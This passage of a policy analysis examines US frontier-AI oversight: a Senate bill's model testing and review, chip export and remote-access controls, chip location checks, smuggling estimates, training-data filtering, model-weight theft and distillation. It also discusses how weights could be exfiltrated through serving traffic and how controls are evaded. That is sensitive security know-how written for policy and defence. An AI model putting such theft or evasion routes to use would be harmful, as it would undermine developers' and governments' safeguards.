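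The other set covers cybersecurity. The director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, would work with the National Security Agency and others to develop or identify standards for protecting model weights. The bill sets no deadline for this, although other parts have a one-year deadline. The office may verify that developers comply but doesn't have to, so it could end up relying on Alder's own account of its security.

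The bill makes red-teaming standards compulsory and fines companies that ignore them. This is much stricter than the summary from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, which described the provision as help for developers in identifying best practices.

### The test against baseline risk

Before releasing its model, Alder would have to run what the sponsors called a "take-home test" on it and send in the results. The head of the office, an Under Secretary of Commerce, would design the test with other agencies.

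The test must determine whether a model's outputs increase the five risks beyond "baseline risk". The bill defines this as a measure of a person's ability to create one of the threats "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". Suppose testers gave 200 people a harmless task that stands in for one step in making a weapon, and let 100 of them use Alder's model while the other 100 had no covered model. If 12 people succeeded with the model and 6 without, the model would have raised the success rate by six percentage points.

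Most of the difficulty lies in choosing whom to test and on what task. The definition refers only to "a person", who could be a student or a professor of virology. The trials in the previous section show how much the result depends on these choices. Alder's model could look dangerous if officials tested novices on questions at a computer, but harmless if they tested them on laboratory work.

The comparison group may use anything except a covered model. That includes textbooks, search engines and any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. As these smaller models improve, the comparison group does better and Alder's model adds less.

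The baseline would exclude rival models above the threshold. Suppose a competitor has been selling an equally capable model for a year. Alder's model would then give most attackers very little that they could not already get, but the test would still compare it with a world in which neither model existed. This seems unfair to Alder, but if the baseline included every model on the market, then once one dangerous model got through, later models that were just as dangerous would pass too.

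The bill does not specify how large an increase is too large. Instead, the Under Secretary would have a year to write standardized rubrics for judging whether a model has "sufficient safeguards" and send them to Congress. The main difficulty is defining "sufficient", because officials could interpret it strictly enough to block almost any capable model or loosely enough to let almost any through.

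Alder would also have an interest in passing its own test. The bill does not expressly provide for government testing, though the Under Secretary could demand more materials during a review and might be able to use that power to get access to the model.

### The review

Once Alder has sent its results and a written notice, the Under Secretary may review the model but does not have to the first time. A reviewer would assess the results against the rubrics, decide whether Alder had done enough to reduce the risks, and check that it had followed the other rules. If the remaining risk to national security was too high, the Under Secretary could prohibit release, but would have to explain why.

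If Alder received a prohibition and contested it at every step, the longest timetable would be:

1. The Under Secretary reviews the model, for up to 90 days.
2. The office notifies Alder of the prohibition within 5 days.
3. Alder requests another review, which the office must carry out within 90 days.
4. The office notifies Alder of the second result within 5 days.
5. Alder appeals to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

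The total is 280 days if Alder makes each request immediately. The company could skip the second review and appeal at once, which would cut the total to 185 days. The bill does not provide for an appeal to a court, although general administrative law would probably allow one.

Nine months is a long time in this industry, but that limit applies only to a model that the government has found dangerous twice. Most developers would presumably face one review or none. A more serious problem for them is that the 90 days start only when the Under Secretary accepts the notice. The bill sets no deadline for accepting it, so a backlog could delay the start by months.

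The Senate sponsors compared their review to that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that examines foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. They left out CFIUS's deadlines, which are the most useful part of the comparison. CFIUS normally has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide. If the companies agree that the law covers their deal, the U.S. Code also requires CFIUS to comment on or accept their notice within 10 business days.

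CFIUS can also impose conditions on a deal instead of blocking it, but the Under Secretary would have no express power to impose conditions. If Alder planned to publish its weights, an official could not order Alder to keep them private and sell access from its own servers. The official would have to prohibit the release, suggest the change in the explanation, and wait for Alder to submit a new plan. This case would have been easier to handle under the framework's tiered licenses.

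### Release while the review is pending

The largest gap in the bill is that its ban on release applies only to a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. No provision expressly stops Alder from releasing the model the same day it sends its notice.

A later prohibition could still make Alder shut off a hosted model, but it would come too late for published weights. The Secretary could try to use the power over timelines to create a waiting period, but a developer might argue that Congress had not authorized a temporary ban. Writing the waiting period into the statute would be much safer.

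Press coverage made the bill sound both stricter and more generous than it was. The bill sets a 90-day deadline for the office to review a model, not a 90-day waiting period for the developer, but FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office 90 days.

FedScoop also repeated the sponsors' claim that the bill would ensure a "presumption of approval", a phrase that does not appear in the bill. The sponsors might argue that the bill has a similar effect, because a developer may release its model unless the government prohibits it. But under such a presumption, an official would normally have to approve a model when the evidence is evenly balanced, and the bill does not require this.

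The office would have little power after release. A review can begin only after a developer gives notice that it wants to deploy a model. If a researcher discovered a serious jailbreak a month after Alder's launch, the Under Secretary would have no clear authority to open a new review and order the model's withdrawal. The bill also does not explain when an updated version needs a new notice.

### Penalties, money and staff

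Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. For other violations, the Under Secretary would issue fines of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the law, for example by ordering a company to stop.

These penalties give a dishonest developer an incentive not to send a notice. If Alder never sent one, the Under Secretary could not start a review, and without a review could not issue a prohibition. Alder would therefore avoid the bill's only criminal penalty and risk only the fine and a court order. The maximum fine would total $90 million after ninety days, which is less than a leading model costs to develop. A better law would make it a crime to knowingly release a covered model without notice.

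The bill authorizes $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The amount is modest for an office that would review models and write standards for chip sellers, cloud companies and developers, though developers would pay for most of the testing.

In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the advocacy group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, praised the bill for providing a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation". The bill would let the Under Secretary hire up to 50 people without following the usual civil service rules on appointment, pay and removal, which would help the office compete with AI companies for staff. Green-Lowe described a team of 50 technical experts, but 50 is the maximum number of these special hires, and the office could also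 have ordinary employees.

Eight named agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each lend at least one employee for a year or more. The Under Secretary would need national security experience and Senate confirmation. The staff would have to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Chemistry is not on that list, although chemical weapons are one of the five risks, so the staff would include chemistry experts only if the Under Secretary decided to add them.

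## What can be controlled through chips and cloud computing?

Congress never passed the senators' bill, but the federal government already regulates part of the hardware stage through export law. Those rules concern foreign buyers, so an American company needs no federal license to fill a data center in Ohio with the fastest AI chips on the market.

### Why chips are a control point

Very few companies can make a leading AI chip. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that developers use for training. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so BIS can require a license for a chip that has never been in the country.

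Chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. Alder, the invented company in the previous section, needed about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100s to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days. With their servers, those chips would draw more than 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed reports of smuggling, pointing out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

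Weight was never much of an obstacle to smuggling these systems, because a server with eight chips fits on a pallet. A smuggler can send pallets through several companies and countries and assemble the cluster at the destination.

### Licenses by performance

BIS decides which chips need a license mainly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The score is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second when it isn't skipping zeros, so its score is:

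990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8-bit precision the chip runs twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the score stays the same. BIS's strictest category starts at a score of 4,800. Using this measure in the senators' bill would have avoided confusion over which of a chip's several speeds to count.

The first export controls, from October 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats this as a mistake because manufacturers could understate the connection speed or make it adjustable, and Chinese developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China until BIS dropped the connection-speed test a year later. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the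 new limits.

The US government has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times since. The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026, BIS issued a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and the government now allows sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. Exporters can now get a license for a chip that was almost impossible to sell legally to China in 2025.

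Congress may soon take the decision on whether to sell China the next generation of chips, Blackwell, away from the administration. In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on December 3, his first public support for the measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

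House and Senate negotiators released their agreed text of the annual defense bill on December 8. It contains the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which deals with location checks, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Neither chamber had held its final vote by December 9. But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so these provisions have a far better chance of becoming law than S. 5616 had.

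### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend chip licensing to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on January 15, 2025, tightened the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain closed models. The rule sorted countries into tiers and would have capped the total computing power that many of them could import.

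The ceilings had complicated exceptions. According to BIS guidance, chips that a company imported under an ordinary license would have counted against the host country's allocation. A company that passed the agency's vetting could instead have received its own allocation in that country. Companies with the highest status could have imported chips without using any of the country's allocation.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but formally removed most of it only on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, but that is true of Order 14110, not the Diffusion Rule. The law firm's account is more reliable because it analyzes the repeal itself. Gayed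 (2026) gives the repeal's official citation in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

The delay left exporters working for a year and a half under a rule that the agency had promised not to enforce, unsure which of the rule's clarifications of older law still applied. The repeal also deleted the export category for model weights, but it kept worldwide jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology.

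### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may be able to rent one. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the speech recognition company iFlytek got access to Nvidia's A100 chips this way, through cloud providers and other third parties. Lawyers generally considered such rentals legal. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that for nearly twenty years, the official view was that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export. The customer sends in data and gets back results, and the chip stays where it is.

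The November 19 rule avoids this difficulty by regulating the chips inside the data center. A seller now needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere abroad if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also applies when an operator takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, even if the operator had no part in the original purchase.

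Twelve million sounds enormous, but it comes to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

If those chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, as in Alder's case, together they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take more than ten years. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese developer from training a frontier model at one foreign site without a license.

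Dividing the work among several sites would not necessarily let a developer avoid the rule, because the rule adds together data centers that share resources and work as a unit. A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies. Coordinating one training run across their networks, which were built for other purposes, would be possible in principle but slow.

The headquarters test is harder to evade with a front company than the test in S. 5616. But a company that moves its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore and has no Chinese parent may fall outside the rule, even if its founders and engineers stay in Shanghai.

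The seller's duty also depends on what it knows. Export law treats a supplier that is aware something is highly probable as knowing it, so a supplier can't protect itself by refusing to ask. But it is still hard to prove what a supplier suspected about a customer's customer.

Because of the risk of diversion, BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the end customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which is so vague that operators would have little idea what to expect.

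BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This unusual authorship may have consequences in court. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about past rentals contestable. The public can comment on the text until January 19.

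A statute would be more legally secure. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items over the internet. The Senate version, S. 3519, has two sponsors from each party, but the bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

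The act would matter even with the new rule in force, because it would apply to chip rentals. A sale from Nvidia to a data center in Virginia is not an export, so a rule about exporting chips appears to leave Chinese customers free to rent from that data center.

### Checks on cloud customers and large data centers

Know-your-customer duties would address the same problem through cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyber attacks. The proposal was still unfinished that December, when The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) suggested an update might come before the end of the year. Trump's revocation of Order 14110 then removed the basis for the reporting duty. The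 identity checks rest on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021, but it is unclear whether the department still plans to adopt them.

Nvidia announced its own rule for checking cloud users on November 30, 2026, the day before Huang's hearings in Congress began. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) describes the company's plan to require smaller cloud providers that rent out its chips to verify users' identities and locations with a special tool. Nvidia has power over these providers because they depend on it for their next shipment. But it also earns money from every chip they buy, and it can relax its rules once Congress loses interest.

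Reporting of large data centers is the least developed of the hardware tools. Executive Order 14110 required it, and BIS proposed quarterly reports in 2024, but the order has been revoked and the proposal depended on it. Officials can still learn a lot from satellite images, building permits and grid connections, but not what a security agency would most want to know, which is who is using the chips and what they are training.

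### Chips that report where they are

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server times the reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data center in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest trusted server is about 300 kilometers away in Singapore. The server sends a chip a message and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later. Light travels 3,000 kilometers in that time, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. Sanya, the nearest large Chinese city, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there, even if its owner has tampered with the network.

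A slow reply proves much less, because signals in optical fiber move at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables don't run straight, and busy networks add delays. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 40 milliseconds to answer when the network is slow, and so might a chip in Shanghai. An inspector would treat repeated slow replies, or none at all, as a reason to visit the data center.

The check works only if each chip's key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key from one chip could answer from Kuala Lumpur while the chip ran in Shanghai. Extracting a key takes skill and has to be repeated for every chip, so it would be a serious burden for a smuggler with ten thousand of them.

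The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location check built in before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The act would not recover chips already smuggled abroad, though a software update could add a location check to some older chips if their owners cooperated.

Tracking chips can also hurt sales abroad. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 and cited American proposals to track chips. A check that reports only a chip's location is much less intrusive than a remote off switch, but foreign customers may not trust that it will never become one. Location checks also have a gap, because a chip that is in Malaysia, as its owner declared, will pass every check even if a Chinese company is renting it.

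### How many chips get through?

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Its researchers had to rely on press reports and other fragmentary evidence. The range is so wide that the controls could have been leaking slightly or failing badly.

A newer and much larger estimate comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.3 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of a server, that would be roughly a million chips, or thirty times as many as Alder needed. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the earlier one covers a single year. SemiAnalysis also sells this kind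 of data, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Even if the true number is a third as high, smugglers have brought in enough chips for several frontier training runs, although the chips probably belong to many different owners.

Prosecutions have caught only a small part of this trade. In one of the larger cases, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. The case involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, perhaps 5,000 chips at typical prices. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

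CSIS cites research that found China's leading nuclear weapons laboratory among the blacklisted organizations getting around the controls. This is much closer to what the senators fear than a company buying chips for a commercial chatbot, though the laboratory may want them for physics simulations rather than AI.

### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls don't expect to keep China from building powerful models forever. They hope to delay it, so that developers and governments have longer to prepare defenses. A simple calculation gives an idea of how long. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power would then have to wait until the requirement had fallen tenfold:

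log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

With a third of the computing power, the delay would be one year. Each further year requires the gap in computing power to triple, so a second, much more drastic cut in supply would add only about as much delay as the first.

The real delay seems to be shorter than this model predicts. Epoch AI, a research group, found that in early 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China had about 15 percent. Under this model, a fivefold gap should produce a lag of nearly a year and a half. But Epoch also found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. Chinese developers may have concentrated their chips on a few large projects, rented chips abroad, or learned from American models and publications. Epoch's count was also incomplete and would have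 missed smuggled chips. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without controls, but these figures give little reason to think the controls have lengthened it by several years.

Opponents argue that the controls will eventually make China stronger. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, contends that the restrictions may help Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese chip designers, in a way that subsidies never could. In this view, Chinese developers who would have preferred Nvidia have to buy domestic chips, and their money and complaints help the domestic makers improve. American companies meanwhile lose revenue that could have paid for research. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or canceled in the weeks after the November rule, though the delayed contracts may still go ahead.

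Some evidence supports this argument. The first controls, in October 2022, were supposed to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometers. Less than a year later, in September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor, a much newer technology, made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. But the phone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chip factory takes years to plan and equip, and SMIC must have started that work well before the controls.

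The argument also assumes that China would stay dependent on Nvidia if it were allowed to buy the company's chips. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington had allowed it. A government that turns down legal American chips to protect its own industry will probably keep supporting that industry whatever the United States sells. More sales would increase Nvidia's revenue and give Chinese developers more computing power now, and both effects are more certain than any lasting dependence.

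Banning exports of finished chips creates customers for Huawei, but controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many of their orders it can fill. As long as the best lithography machines are out of reach, extra demand will raise Huawei's prices and waiting times faster than its output. The two kinds of control therefore work better together, and frequent reversals like those over the H20 undermine both. Lifting a ban lets more chips into China, and reimposing it gives Chinese buyers another reason not to rely on American suppliers.

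### Why a criminal hardly notices

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, but running a finished one takes far fewer, and a large open-weight model can run on one or two servers. A criminal group that rented ten servers with eight chips each would use about a tenth of the computing power that the November rule counts as significant. Even if the group used more, the rule would apply only if it were a company from one of the listed countries.

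Most of the attackers in Anthropic's cases used Claude through Anthropic's own service and didn't rent chips. Export licenses and location checks would not have affected them, because the model ran on chips that Anthropic was entitled to use.

Identity checks by cloud companies could help a little more. If a group rented servers to run an open-weight model, the provider would have a name and payment details to give investigators, which would deter some criminals. Others would use stolen accounts, just as criminals already use stolen API keys.

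Small specialized models are a more worrying gap because they could contribute to biological weapons. Order 14110 required reports on biology models trained with 10^23 operations, which 760 H100s could perform in about four days at the rate calculated above. Evo 2, the specialized model of genetic data, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, which the same chips could perform in less than three months. A foreign weapons program could therefore train its own version on rented hardware without crossing the threshold for a license.

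## What can be overseen during training, and can theft be prevented?

Chip controls affect who can start a large training run. Once an American company has started one, the government could still ask about early test results, the training data and how well the company guards the weights. In 2024 the government required the largest developers to answer some of these questions, but dropped the requirement in January 2025.

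### The reporting rule of 2024

Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act for the legal authority to demand information from private companies. Congress passed this law in 1950 to help the government meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. It lets the president require reports from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defense. On January 26, 2024, BIS used this authority to send a compulsory survey to companies that were developing or planning the largest models.

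That September BIS proposed to make the reports regular. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a company would have to email the agency every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. They would cover:

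- training under way or planned, and how the company protects it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and holds the weights, and what stops someone from stealing them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company did about them;
- anything else about the model's safety or its risks to national security.

The survey would have taken companies very little time. BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that at most 15 companies were above its thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

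However, the timetable had a gap that could let a company nearly finish a run before reporting it. A notice due on April 15 would list plans up to October 15. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier sections, decided on April 16 to start a 90-day run the next day. Its next notice would be due on July 15, just as the run was ending, and its answers to BIS's questions would not be due until August. A company that has to buy 32,000 chips plans further ahead, so the gap would matter mostly for runs in existing data centers.

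The proposal was also vague about what counts as one run. It defined training to include initial training and later fine-tuning, but did not specify whether a company had to add together the operations used in each. If Alder used 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total would be above the threshold although neither part was. This matters more as developers put more of their computing power into the later stages.

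BIS would have received information but could not have stopped a training run or ordered a company to improve its security, because the part of the law it relied on only lets it ask questions. Even that use of the law was contentious. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, noted that the order depended on a Cold War defense law. BIS argued that military suppliers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure.

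No court had to decide whether that was enough, because President Trump revoked Order 14110. A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. BIS never finalized the proposal. Reviving it would also require the Defense Production Act to still be in force. Congress extended most of the act only to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, and the reporting power is not in one of the few permanent sections.

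Early notice would let officials check a company's security in time, but it would help less in judging the model. Developers can test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, but these have not had the later training that makes a model good at long tasks. A harmless result from a checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will be harmless.

Collecting these reports also creates a new target for spies, because federal systems would hold details of many companies' models. The Congressional Research Service has warned of this risk with Order 14409. The same objection applies to a training register, though the register would not need to contain the weights.

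### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can make a model less dangerous by leaving certain material out of its training. S. 5616 would have let officials require this, but the clearest recent example was voluntary. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material related to cyber attacks from the training data and the exercises used in later training. Moonshot kept the material that teaches general programming.

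The company was about to publish the weights, so it could not rely on account checks or monitoring. It said it did not want an open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
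|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3, and anyone who wants a model that is better at hacking can download DeepSeek's instead. This is probably close to the best result one can expect for cyber attacks, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing the program, and Moonshot wanted its model to be excellent at programming.

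Biology may be more promising, because dangerous work there depends more on specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. This did not harm the models' general abilities, and they still lacked the removed knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. However, the models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, and a well-funded group could retrain them for longer than the researchers did.

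Unlike most other safeguards, data removal still works after a thief has taken the weights. Account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a stolen copy.

### How hard is it to steal a model?

The usual standard for security against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, published by RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. The report lists 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights, from bribing employees to tampering with equipment before delivery, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should usually stop.

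| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state service on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

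In 2024, RAND's team thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies.

Developers' public security targets have been lower. Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to stop criminals, terrorists and most corporate spies. It said the measures were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state programs that target the company with new methods, so it promised less than RAND's level 4. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Both policies came before the Mythos models, whose weights would be much more valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

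One useful defense is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Forkast puts Kimi K3's weights at 1.4 terabytes, or about 11.2 trillion bits. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy them in about three hours. The difficulty is that those machines also have to send answers to customers. If 100,000 people are receiving answers at once, at about 1,600 bits a second each, the legitimate traffic comes to 160 million bits a second. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic would need:

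11.2 trillion ÷ 1.6 million = 7 million seconds, or 81 days

That gives the developer almost three months to notice, compared with an afternoon.

Stopping a determined state from stealing the weights would take much more. The developer would have to keep the weights on an isolated network and encrypt them everywhere except inside the chips that use them. It would also have to vet everyone with access, require two people to approve any copying, and check its hardware for tampering. A developer that rents space in several companies' data centers would have to do the same at each one. The main drawback is slower research, because the people who study and improve a model work with its weights every day.

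Theft by employees is the hardest kind to prevent. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers by pasting their contents into a notes app on his work laptop and uploading the result to a personal account. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. This method would not work for a terabyte of weights, but Ding could use it for months because he was entitled to read the files.

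The government's own tools are poorly suited to preventing the theft of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted the export of weights, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the first restrictions of their kind, but an export license requirement doesn't stop someone from stealing them. Direct help to companies is more promising. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, tells the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could include joint testing and technical support. Companies can decline this help, whereas S. 5616 would have made its security standards compulsory.

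### Copying a model without stealing it

Instead of stealing a model's weights, a rival can buy its answers and train on them, a method called distillation. The developer sends a strong model, the "teacher", a large number of questions and saves the replies. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the "student", until the teacher's replies become the ones the student is most likely to produce. If the replies include the teacher's reasoning, the student can also learn how to work through a problem.

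Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers' terms of use forbid using their models' outputs to build a competitor.

The method is cheap. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of replies would cost $150,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. But the student model still needs a capable base model and a lot of computing power, and it learns only what the questions elicit in the replies.

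On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

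The companies reportedly got around regional bans through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When one route was blocked, their software switched to another.

Developers had made similar accusations before. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with about 13 million of the exchanges coming from MiniMax and only about 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic has since attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

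Some details of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after the first versions of V3 and R1 came out. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to both models, but the dates still don't fit. The list for Moonshot also includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models, whose license allows this kind of use. These mistakes don't disprove the main accusation, which agrees with what Anthropic saw on its own service.

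### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' strategy and infer this from the scale of the campaigns. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026, Reuters reported. Other Chinese accounts stress original work. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* says Moonshot built Kimi K3 with an architecture of its own design and better training methods, which together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous generation. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier in the year that a shortage of computing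 power had forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

Both explanations could be true, and the volume of copied text doesn't show how much each contributed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion copied tokens would be less than a tenth of one percent of the total. But a small amount of excellent reasoning text, used late in training, can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

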